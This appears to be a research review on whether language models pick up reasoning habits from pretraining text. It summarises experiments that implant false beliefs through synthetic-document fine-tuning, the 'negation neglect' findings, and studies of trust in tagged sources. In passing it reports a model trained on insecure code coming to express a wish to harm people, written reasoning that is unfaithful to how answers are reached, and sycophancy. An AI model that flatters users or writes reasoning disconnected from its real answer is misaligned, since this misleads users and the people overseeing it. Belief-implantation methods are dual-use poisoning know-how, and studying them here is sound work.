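# Do Language Models Learn Habits of Reasoning from Pretraining Text?

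## Beliefs, habits of reasoning, and what pretraining could teach

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers give it an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and adjust it until it assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. In the process, the network learns many claims about the world, including true ones, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and many false ones that people often repeat.

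People also write down how they react to claims. One commenter accepts a headline because it mentions a doctor. A juror asks in a memoir how the witness could have read a number plate at that distance. A fan explains away the third bad review of a favourite film. These are ways of getting from evidence to a conclusion, some much better than others, and a network that learns to predict the text might learn them too. If it does, this matters in practice because developers can correct false claims individually, but a bad way of weighing testimony will spoil answers on subjects that nobody thought to check.

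### The difference between a belief and a habit

In this report, a model's *belief* is whatever it treats as true, as shown by the answers it gives or the probability it puts on them. The word implies nothing about whether the model is conscious. An *epistemic habit* is a stable tendency, across subjects, in how the model turns evidence, testimony or doubt into an answer. Examples would be credulity and motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome.

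The difference is easiest to see in people. Suppose two readers come across the claim that a certain bridge closed last Tuesday, and each gives it a 50% chance of being true. Then the same witness tells both of them that the bridge did close. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability theory for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

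and it is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A cautious reader thinks the witness is three times as likely to say the bridge closed if it did close than if it stayed open, so even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A trusting reader puts the ratio at nineteen and ends at 19 to 1, or 95%. Both readers started with the same belief and did the arithmetic correctly, but they ended twenty percentage points apart because they gave the testimony different weight.

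We could not have learned this from the final number alone, because someone who began at 86% and gave the witness the cautious ratio of three would also finish at 95%. So if a model is very sure of something after reading a testimonial, the reason could be its trust in testimonials or what it thought beforehand.

The ratio of nineteen may itself reflect only a belief about this witness. That is the case if the trusting reader knows the witness to be careful and would treat a stranger quite differently. The reader has a habit only if they are similarly generous with other witnesses and on other subjects. This is why the definition requires stability across subjects, and why a study of a single topic cannot establish a habit, however large its effect.

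To apply any of this to a model, we need a way to measure its degree of belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and separately adding up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure") and all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in p is then assent / (assent + dissent). Dividing by the sum excludes cases where the model changes the subject or declines to answer.

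The probability a model reports might still depend on how the question is asked. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking models for sixteen different outputs (probabilities, ratings, decisions, bets) on each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models this worked well. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and in the best models one plain request for a probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power. Weaker models were noisier, and many of them changed their decision threshold when the same choice was presented as a bet. Results from small research models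 therefore need care, because an apparent difference in how they respond to evidence may only reflect how they respond to the wording of the question.

### The stages of training

A chatbot could acquire a habit of reasoning at any of several stages of training. Developers start with *pretraining*, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Many then add *mid-training*, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective mix that often contains instructions and reasoning traces (written intermediate steps that lead to an answer). The result is a *base model*. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts and responses, followed by preference training, which pushes the model toward responses that people or a scoring model prefer.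 It may end with reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths problems. Some developers publish *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model from different points in training, which outsiders can use to see when a tendency appeared. A base model that has had mid-training has already been trained on a good deal of text that someone chose for its reasoning, so its habits need not come from the open web.

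### The argument from imitation

Pretraining might teach habits of reasoning because knowing how an author reasons helps to predict what the author will write. Suppose a document reports a rumour, says who spread it, and then gives the author's verdict. Authors with the same facts reach different verdicts, so a model will predict better if it infers what sort of author is writing and how that sort of author gets from rumour to verdict. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the extreme example of a text that sets out to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so there is little for a model to have memorised. To continue the text plausibly, it has to predict what else a person who believed it would say.

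One can write the argument as a mixture over kinds of writer, with k standing for a kind:

p(next | context) = Σₖ p(k | context) × p(next | context, k)

The term p(k | context) is the probability that a writer of kind k wrote the text, given the text so far. The term p(next | context, k) is the probability that such a writer would continue the text in a given way. Multiplying the two terms for each kind of writer and adding the results gives the prediction.

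Suppose a corpus has two equally common kinds of writer, credulous and sceptical. When a writer reports a rumour, the next sentence endorses it 90% of the time if the writer is credulous and 30% of the time if the writer is sceptical. A new document opens with a rumour that a medicine cures migraine, and nothing yet shows which kind of writer wrote it. The probability that the next sentence endorses the rumour is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

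Now suppose that the same document had earlier reported a rumour about a fixed horse race, and that the author had endorsed it. A credulous writer is three times as likely to endorse a rumour (0.9 against 0.3), so by Bayes' rule the odds that the author is credulous go from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. The probability that the author endorses the medicine rumour becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the author had scoffed at the race rumour instead, the probability that the author is credulous would have dropped to 12.5%, and the probability of an endorsement to about 0.38. Although horse racing has no bearing on migraine, the author's response to the first rumour changes the prediction because it is evidence of how this author handles rumours.

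This gives three hypotheses about what pretraining leaves behind.

The *claims-only hypothesis* is that models learn only what people assert and how often. In the example, such a model would give the endorsement the same probability regardless of what the author had thought of the horse race.

According to the *repertoire hypothesis*, models learn many ways of handling evidence, and the context selects among them. Such a model matches the credulity or scepticism of the document in its context, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself is credulous or sceptical.

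On the *default hypothesis*, models have the repertoire and also lean toward one part of it. Every mixture has some starting weights (half and half in the example), so the version worth testing is that the weights are uneven, that the lean appears across subjects and phrasings, and that it takes some effort to change. Pretraining could produce such a lean if one way of handling evidence dominates the text. Post-training could also produce it by making one character the normal speaker, and much of the difficulty in this area is telling these two causes apart.

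### Where the idea comes from

Andreas's paper is the usual starting point, and it contains a toy experiment close to the formula above. The experiment uses an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has one author. Some authors believe a set of propositions A, others believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without authorship labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. Still, each article stayed consistent with one type of author. By the fifth token, the network's internal state predicted that type with 98% accuracy, and setting the state by hand to the average for A articles made the network produce A-type text 89% of the time.

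That is a repertoire of beliefs. The three types of author differ in what they believe, and none of them ever receives any evidence. The experiment supports the mechanism in the formula, but it doesn't show that the mechanism extends to habits of reasoning.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful sources resemble one another in style and content, so a model can group them into a truthful persona (a character or identity it can write as) and group unreliable sources into another. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. Since knowing the facts about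 blood types doesn't help with a question about climate, the fine-tuning must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of particular facts.

It is less clear how general the improvement is. Human judges put the improved figure at 58%. On a second set of misconceptions, the gain was about five points, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer to the original questions because many contain a false assumption, and a model could learn that pattern. Alpaca had also already been through instruction training, so it is unclear how much pretraining contributed.

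Their arithmetic experiment controls the training text completely, and its result is more instructive. Small networks were trained on equations by several simulated authors, each of whom used the right or the wrong meaning of various operators. When the reliable authors were reliable on every operator, the networks predicted that a reliable author would be right about an operator even if the training text included none of that author's work on it. When each author was reliable on a different handful of operators, the networks no longer generalised this way, and even predicted that the most reliable new author would be wrong. So networks can learn a general trait from text when the writers who have it are recognisably alike. Applying this to habits of reasoning assumes that people who are careful with evidence about vaccines also tend to be careful about football transfers, and that they sound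 careful on both subjects. This is plausible up to a point.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, presents the current form of the idea. Pretraining yields a model that can simulate a vast range of characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. This explains some odd results, such as the finding that a model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a wish to harm people, because both behaviors fit the same sort of character. If the account is right, a default habit would be a trait of the Assistant, built from what the model learned in pretraining. In its summary of the work, Anthropic expresses doubt about how complete the account is and whether it will still fit models that go through longer and heavier post-training.

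### Wording without the disposition

A weakness of the argument from imitation is that a model might learn where in a paragraph sensible people write "let's check the source" and write it there too, without the check ever affecting the conclusion.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) studies a very small version of this problem. The researchers trained small transformers (the standard network design for language models) on arithmetic with one written middle step, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then the answer. In some of the training examples, they corrupted the starting problem, the middle step, or both. After training, they altered the middle step by hand. In models trained with little corruption, the answer followed the altered step. Above a certain threshold of corruption, the models still wrote a middle step but got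 their answer from the original problem.

The problem the objection describes does happen, but not always. Even clean data did not guarantee the good outcome, because a network that ignored the written step would have predicted clean text equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute the outcome to a bias in training toward the simpler rule, since finishing from the written step takes one operation and starting again from the problem takes two. People often decide first and find reasons later. Where their reasons are a poor guide to their conclusions, a model trained on human text may learn to write reasons without using them to reach its own conclusions.

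Researchers can test how far a trained tendency spreads in full-sized models, though they can't corrupt the arithmetic of a whole corpus. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, all written from the perspective of someone with a single belief about themselves, for instance that they are incapable. Merely copying the wording should shift a model's other responses in no particular direction, while picking up a gloomy tone should raise all the negative beliefs together. The change was mostly more specific, with choices on a questionnaire the models hadn't been trained on moving 14 to 24 percentage points toward the belief behind the reactions.

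Stronger evidence comes from factual questions, on which Wu and colleagues compared versions of the models trained to be "incapable" with versions trained to be "capable". When required to answer, both got about the same number right. When "I don't know" was an option, the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one on questions that both could answer correctly. In the terms set out above, the two versions had the same beliefs about the questions but differed in a habit, their readiness to withhold an answer.

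This is good evidence that a model can acquire a disposition from text that never mentions it. But these were chat models that had finished their training, and the new text all reflected the same belief. Specificity for the trained belief dropped when Wu and colleagues swapped in reactions from a rival belief, more than when they swapped in neutral ones. Pretraining text is highly varied. If mixing has the same effect there, one would expect pretraining to teach a model a range of dispositions more readily than a strong lean toward one.

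### Architecture and the training objective

Another objection is that models have stable tendencies but did not learn them from anyone. Some models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and these mistakes look nothing like imitation. Marks and colleagues attribute them to the limits of the underlying network, much as an author's own intelligence limits how clever a character they can write. Andreas likewise lists causes unrelated to what the writers of the training text were like: a network of fixed depth can do only so much computation per token, and training can leave the model with a wrong inference about what sort of author is writing.

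The training objective may matter as much as the network. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that human text is full of measuring, citing and correcting, but a model that answers from text alone has only the products of those activities and little access to the checks themselves. When a scientist repeats a measurement and reports it, a model can learn to predict the report without measuring anything. That gap could cause some of the model's overconfidence, even if the writers it learned from were modest.

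These findings don't rule out a role for text. But similarity to human error is weak evidence of copying, since a network and a person might arrive at the same shortcut separately. The two causes can also act together. In the arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues, corruption in the text and the training process's bias toward simple rules together determined which procedure the networks learned.

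### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some authors would object to attributing beliefs or habits of reasoning to models at all. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven ways in which human judgment and model output differ, including grounding, motivation and metacognition, and concludes that models imitate the surface of an epistemic agent without being one. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as reliable transmitters of knowledge that lack access to the reasons behind it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticizes arguments for denying that models have minds, calls such views deflationism and the opposite views inflationism.

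Hofweber and colleagues offer a more selective argument, that purely pretrained models lack beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas an act of imagination is not. The function of a purely pretrained model's internal states is to help match the training text, and a state that misrepresents the world but predicts the text well fulfills that function perfectly. So those states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can change the states' function, and so can perception or pretraining on text selected for its truth. Andreas similarly argues that when the writers in a corpus disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a view, and that beliefs exist only for the particular author it is simulating.

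Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), use an experiment to argue the other side. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial language for putting things in order, and tested whether the models' degrees of belief obeyed logic and probability theory. After pretraining they did not, even though the training texts were consistent. After further training on text they had generated themselves, the models were much more coherent and could adjust related beliefs to new evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The artificial language limits how far the result generalizes, but the experiment does show that models can learn coherence from text alone. It also fits the suspicion that plain pretraining isn't enough.

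Whether language models have beliefs matters less for the study of their reasoning habits than it may seem. Whether a model's answer moves from 50% to 75% or to 95% after the same testimony is a fact about its output, whatever one calls the state behind it. Smolin and Wilder accordingly leave the philosophical question open and ask only whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. The deflationist position is also compatible with the influence of text, since if models merely transmit what they were given, the quality of the reasoning in the training text ought to matter a great deal. The dispute does affect who can be said to have the habit. If Andreas is right, a base model has no credulity of its own but can continue text as either a credulous or a sceptical author would, and the default hypothesis would apply first of all to the assistant that post-training produces.

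### Telling the hypotheses apart

Experimenters have a few ways to make progress here, and they work best in combination.

To hold beliefs fixed, researchers can pick questions on which two models already agree, then give both the same piece of testimony and compare how far each model's answer moves. Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison on questions that both model versions answered correctly. A stricter test deletes the relevant factual knowledge and checks whether the tendency survives. If models learn only claims, matching the claims should make the differences disappear.

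Researchers can test for a habit of reasoning by varying the subject. A model that habitually gives too much weight to confident strangers on medicine should do so on plumbing as well. To test the repertoire hypothesis, researchers can vary the context too. They can add a passage showing how a document's author treats a rumour about horses, then check whether the model's prediction about migraine changes, as it did from 0.60 to 0.75 in the worked case. To find the model's default, they can remove every hint about the author and measure which way its predictions lean and how many hints it takes to shift them.

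Researchers can compare stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) did this for traits including sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. The study searched checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters, for directions in the network's internal activity that make its output more sycophantic when added. Such directions existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still worked on the finished chat model. This result fits the repertoire hypothesis and is evidence against the idea that post-training builds sycophancy from nothing. It does not show that the model is sycophantic by default, because a network can be easy to steer toward a behavior without tending toward it on its own. The calibration of base models, meaning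 the match between their confidence and how often they are right, can be compared without steering the network.

The most direct test is to change the training text and keep everything else the same, but this is expensive and the results can be hard to interpret. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on text about a desired character from the start of pretraining. The aim was to instil values rather than ways of handling evidence, but the pattern is relevant. At the end of pretraining, these models scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and ordinary models scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training designed to bring the character out. Pretraining may therefore teach a model something that tests of the base model don't detect, while a strong result in a chatbot may come entirely from post-training.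 To measure what the text contributed, an experimenter has to give both versions identical post-training and test them before and after it.

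## Fine-tuning experiments on false and unreliable text

Rebuilding a pretraining corpus to see what models learn from it is expensive, so researchers mostly continue training an existing model on a few thousand false or unreliable documents and look at what it asserts afterwards. These experiments test whether the learning process is credulous, meaning that the model comes to assert whatever its training text asserts, even when that text contains good reasons for doubt. A finished model can also be credulous, in that it accepts doubtful claims in its prompt, but that and how models rank the sources in a prompt are separate subjects.

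A model could have either fault without the other. Next-token training makes the training text more probable, and no step in it checks whether the text is true. Training could still draw on what the model has already learned. Given an article about a hoax, a model that has learned what "hoax" means could learn that the hoax exists without treating its claims as true. If training doesn't work this way, a model will learn the rumour a careful writer reported without the doubt the writer expressed.

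### Claims marked as false

Most of these experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers use one model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present a false claim as established fact, then train another model to predict the text, much as in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that this can implant beliefs quite deeply. After training on 40,000 documents about the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, a model used that temperature in code for a smart oven. Models trained this way also usually maintained their false claims through a four-turn debate.

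Slocum and colleagues also tried putting a disclaimer at the top of every document, saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. It had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims, although the model could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them.

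In 2026, another group of researchers tried much heavier warnings and named the effect *negation neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after the text warning that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions, some designed to catch a model that was only repeating what it had read.

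The original model endorsed the claims in 2.5% of its answers. Training on documents without warnings raised this to 92.4%, and training on documents with warnings raised it to 88.6%. Adding reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead, the rate was only 15.3%. The model could evidently use the warnings when they were in its prompt, but they had little effect when it was trained on them.

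The researchers also tried marking the claims as fiction, or as having a 3% probability of being true, on a smaller Qwen model. Belief still rose from an average of 12% to above 97% whichever label they used. They also found negation neglect in every other model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

Two changes to the documents did reduce belief. When the warnings included the true version of events (the sprinter Noah Lyles won that race), belief fell to 39.9%. When the researchers wrote new documents with the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims they tested and 7% for the other. The second claim was that a made-up man was a dentist, which the documents denied. The model also denied it in open conversation but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank, because training on hundreds of denials had taught it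 to associate his name with the word. Belief dropped to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict the words about dentistry.

### Why the warnings fail

The proposed explanation is that training has a bias toward representing claims as true. Write w for the warning and d for the rest of the document. Training on d lowers the loss

−log p(d | w)

which is the penalty for predicting the document badly. A network can lower it by treating the claim in d as true everywhere, or by making d likely only after a warning and denying the claim elsewhere. If every document about the claim carries a warning, both solutions can fit the documents equally well, and something other than the data has to choose between them.

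The negation neglect researchers checked this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained a model on the marked documents together with 150 questions whose answers never endorsed the claim. The model learned to predict the documents while denying the eruption, and its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the questions. When they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. So a network can represent the claim as false and predict the documents just as well, but further training on the documents alone moves it away from that solution. Wang and colleagues saw a similar preference in their arithmetic experiment, but the source of the bias in the Vesuvius case is still unexplained.

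In a small additional experiment, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to produce the document in reply. The model did not adopt the belief at all, probably because it could copy the relevant information from the message instead of storing it.

This may also explain a result that Slocum and colleagues interpret differently. They trained a model on chats whose system prompt (the standing instructions above a conversation) set out a false story and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the model afterwards showed no belief in the story. They suggest that the training affected only a role the model was playing and left its ordinary truthful character unchanged. That could be right, but because the prompt supplied the story, the model may not have needed to memorise it.

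### Warnings on bad examples

Warnings seem to have equally little effect when the text demonstrates something instead of asserting it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Before this training, 16.7% of the model's answers to programming requests contained the same flaws as that code. Training on the code without warnings raised the rate to 83.3%, and training on the same kind of code with labels such as "DO NOT USE" raised it to 76.7%. Training on prose about the flaws, without any code, raised it to 33.3%.

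Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings offered essentially no protection, since the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is not statistically significant. But all the rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests about thirty answers per condition, and a test that small could well miss a true benefit of twenty percentage points. It is more telling that every answer from the model trained with warnings also contained the warning. The model had learned to write "DO NOT USE" before the code instead of learning to avoid the code.

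The negation neglect study found a similar effect with conversations in which an assistant behaves badly. When each conversation had a preface stating that models should not respond this way, one model still learned the behavior about as readily as it did without the preface, though this was not true of every model.

### Learning which sources to trust

There is also evidence that training can teach a model to discount a source (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first circulated in 2023). The "meta-learning" in the title means learning how to learn, and it is implicit because nobody designed the training to produce it.

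They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias. Some training examples were definitions that linked an alias to a person, and others were questions and answers about the alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, labeled here as R for reliable and U for unreliable. The actual tags were random six-character strings, chosen so that they had no meaning before training.

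In the first phase of training, the model gets the definition "R xyz Cleopatra" and, as separate examples, questions about xyz whose answers are true of Cleopatra, for instance that xyz was a queen. It also gets "U abc Socrates", but the answers about abc are false of Socrates, for instance that abc lived in the United Kingdom. Across many such people, only the definitions with R help to predict the answers.

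The second phase trains the model only on definitions of new people, such as "R bgn Darwin" and "U qwe Curie". The model then does better on questions about bgn than on questions about qwe, which shows that it did not absorb the two definitions equally. When asked what qwe did, it may answer "king", as if it had never learned that qwe was Marie Curie.

This is odd because nothing in the second phase trains the model to treat the tags differently. That phase contains no questions, and the model learns to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first phase must have changed what the model learns from a definition.

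Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on gradients, the directions in which training examples push the network's weights. For a person defined with R, the definition and the questions can push the weights the same way because both fit the same facts, whereas for a person defined with U, the two pushes conflict. The first phase may therefore move the network to a region where the push from any new R definition also improves its answers about that person. When the researchers measured gradients for people the model had not yet trained on, the two pushes lined up better for R than for U. The effect also shrank when each update averaged over more examples, as the theory predicts, though accuracy fell generally in those runs.

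The difference between the tags was small but consistent across repeated runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, and a weak version appeared in a tiny network trained from scratch on number puzzles. One result fits the main finding less well. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with R. It may have learned to distrust U more than to trust R, although it did better with R than with the new tag when the researchers merged the two phases into one.

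### Whether these results conflict

The experiments are compatible in one respect. The tags in the alias experiment mattered because a network that ignored them and treated every definition in the first phase as true would get many of the questions wrong. In the negation neglect experiment, treating Sheeran's medal as real does not make a network worse at predicting any other text in the training set.

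The two changes that did help there fit this account. A correction adds text about the real winner, which a network that has learned that Sheeran won will predict badly. Putting "did not" inside the sentence changes the words the network has to predict. But a plain denial may not be fully effective. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran only their second phase, with "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model showed more learning from the "is" statements than from the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about details such as the person's country.

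Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a model can come to rely heavily on a cue that its training text consistently confirms. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of different false facts, each preceded by its fact inside a special tag. They then tested the model by putting new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model treated such a fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. Since the test facts were new, this is closer to a narrow learned habit of accepting what appears in that tag than to a set of learned beliefs. The model also gave up these facts more easily than ordinary implanted beliefs when a user pushed back.

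The findings on implicit meta-learning and negation neglect still conflict. Pretraining text presumably includes many hoaxes, retractions and works of fiction, along with other text in which the difference between true and false matters. If implicit meta-learning worked strongly on such text, models would already tend to discount anything labelled as fabricated before fine-tuning began. The models tested for negation neglect did not do this, at least when the label was outside the sentence that made the claim.

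Slocum and colleagues tested whether apparent credibility produces the same priming. They rewrote their documents to attribute the false claim to well-known institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and the model's measured belief in the claim was the same in all three cases. This is only a moderately hard test, because the invented institutions were unfamiliar rather than discredited. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic.

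Training on many labeled false claims, together with other documents that consistently treat those claims as false, might teach a model what the warnings mean. The negation neglect paper reports a small test of this, with mixed to negative results. So the difference in cues explains the pattern reasonably well after the fact, but nobody has yet used it to make the warnings effective.

How firmly a model comes to believe a false claim also depends partly on the claim itself. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training predicted fairly well how firmly it would believe the claim afterwards. The model's existing beliefs limit what it accepts, even where the warning in the document does not.

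### Familiar fiction and invented facts

A model's existing knowledge of a fictional world may be a better cue that a statement is fictional than any label. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, with statements about things that don't exist, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. They tested how much a model's judgments of true statements shift when one of these groups counts as true.

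In one version of the test, researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads truth or falsity from a model's internal activity, and then retrained it with one group of statements relabelled as true. Across sixteen models, relabelling the invented statements made the probe reject about 47% of the true word definitions it had previously accepted, while relabelling the fictional statements made it reject about 6%. For true statements about cities, the figures were 2.3% and 0.4%. Random noise produced 2.0%, so the invented statements had little more effect than noise on the city statements.

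They also put a hundred statements of one kind into the prompt and then asked the models about true statements. The models stopped affirming about 59% of the true city statements they had affirmed before when the prompt contained invented statements, and 43% when it contained fictional ones. Invented statements also had the larger effect for medicine and word definitions, but the gap was smaller.

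Dies and colleagues did not change the models' weights, so their study can't show that fiction does less damage in training. It does suggest that models keep familiar fiction somewhat apart from fact, while unfamiliar falsehoods lie closer to the truths they resemble. An informal observation from the negation neglect work fits this. Kimi K2.5, trained on documents about an earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023, often mentioned the event in its reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of a film. The model could attribute the earthquake to a known disaster film, but there is no film about Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres.

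Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's distinction between real and fictional things. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked a 14-billion-parameter model whether various things were real or fictional. It originally gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. After fine-tuning on synthetic documents that had nothing to do with him, it gave 55%. In probes of the model's internal activity, real things came to look less real and made-up things changed little, which does not fit a general increase in credulity.

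### From thousands of documents to trillions of tokens

The Harry Potter result calls for caution about the method, because Nutter and colleagues trained a finished chat model. When they instead learned the same update on the base model and added it to the chat model's weights, the resulting model gave Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real. Some of the effect of fine-tuning a chat model is therefore damage to its post-training, but that damage explains little of the uptake of false claims. On five claims from the negation neglect work, the belief score was 82 with the update learned on the base model, compared with 93 when the chat model was trained directly.

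Fine-tuning experiments also devote a much larger share of the training text to a single claim than pretraining does. Slocum and colleagues needed between one and five million tokens about a claim before belief typically appeared. Five million tokens would be one part in a million of a five-trillion-token pretraining corpus, but half of all documents in their main fine-tuning runs concerned the claim. Pretraining text also usually includes material that conflicts with a claim. The negation neglect researchers report informally that when they mixed equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and documents with the denial inside the sentence itself, the denials had the stronger effect for the least plausible claims.

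Models don't generally believe that the events in novels happened, so negation neglect can't affect all of pretraining. But the web also has many reviews and encyclopedia entries that describe Harry Potter as a character, and a model could learn that he is fictional from those alone, without recognizing the novels themselves as fiction.

Pretraining may provide poorer cues for telling sources apart than the tag Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model, which was perfectly reliable and always in the same place. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining documents arrive in no particular order and without information about their source, and that a model often doesn't see several of them together. It has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

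Fine-tuning experiments can show that next-token training doesn't automatically make a model apply its reading ability to its own training text, and that under favourable conditions a model can learn to discount a source. They can't show how strong either effect was in pretraining, and they don't show that the resulting model is credulous. A model that has learned a false Olympic result may still weigh new testimony sensibly. Researchers target that ability much more directly when they train models on the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

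Retracted scientific papers are the closest to a natural version of the experiment, since journals often add a notice at the top and leave the text unchanged. The negation neglect researchers ran rough trials in which models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject, yet identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. This looks like negation neglect, but the training data probably also included copies from before the retraction, which may have outnumbered those with the notice.

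## Bias benchmarks and their causes: pretraining or instruction data

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers train a model on a chosen text and measure how the model changes. They can also start with the errors that finished models make and try to trace them to a stage of training. They know which errors to look for because psychologists have spent fifty years documenting *cognitive biases*, errors of judgment that people make in a predictable direction on many subjects. A model that showed the same bias on many subjects would have an epistemic habit.

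### How a bias benchmark works

Each question in a bias benchmark has two versions. The control version is neutral, while the treatment version contains something that should make no difference but tends to sway people. In anchoring, for example, people's estimates are pulled toward a number they have just seen. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The manager only has to give the share in the control version, but in the treatment version must first say whether it will be more than 74%.

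The test comes from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues with 30,000 such cases, covering 30 biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses a selection of them and scores the answers as

s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

Here T and C are the average positions on the answer scale in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people usually err. If there are eleven options from 0% to 100%, and the anchor moves the average answer from 50% to 70%, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. A score of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and a negative score means the model's answers moved the other way. Malberg and colleagues instead divide by the larger of the two answers, which gives 20/70, or about 0.29, for the same pair. Comparing the signs of scores across studies is therefore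 safer than comparing their sizes.

A positive score doesn't always reflect a mistake. A manager who hears "74%" might reasonably take it as a hint about what is normal at the company.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, leaves less room for this excuse. Consider this syllogism:

All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent things. Therefore, some diamonds are transparent things.

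The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the transparent gems might all be sapphires. The error is easier to see in a control version with invented words: all zint are thade, some thade are snaff things, therefore some zint are snaff things.

This is the clearest case of a habit that distorts reasoning, because the belief involved is correct. A model is right to treat diamonds as transparent, and makes a mistake only if it uses that knowledge to answer a question about logic.

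### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

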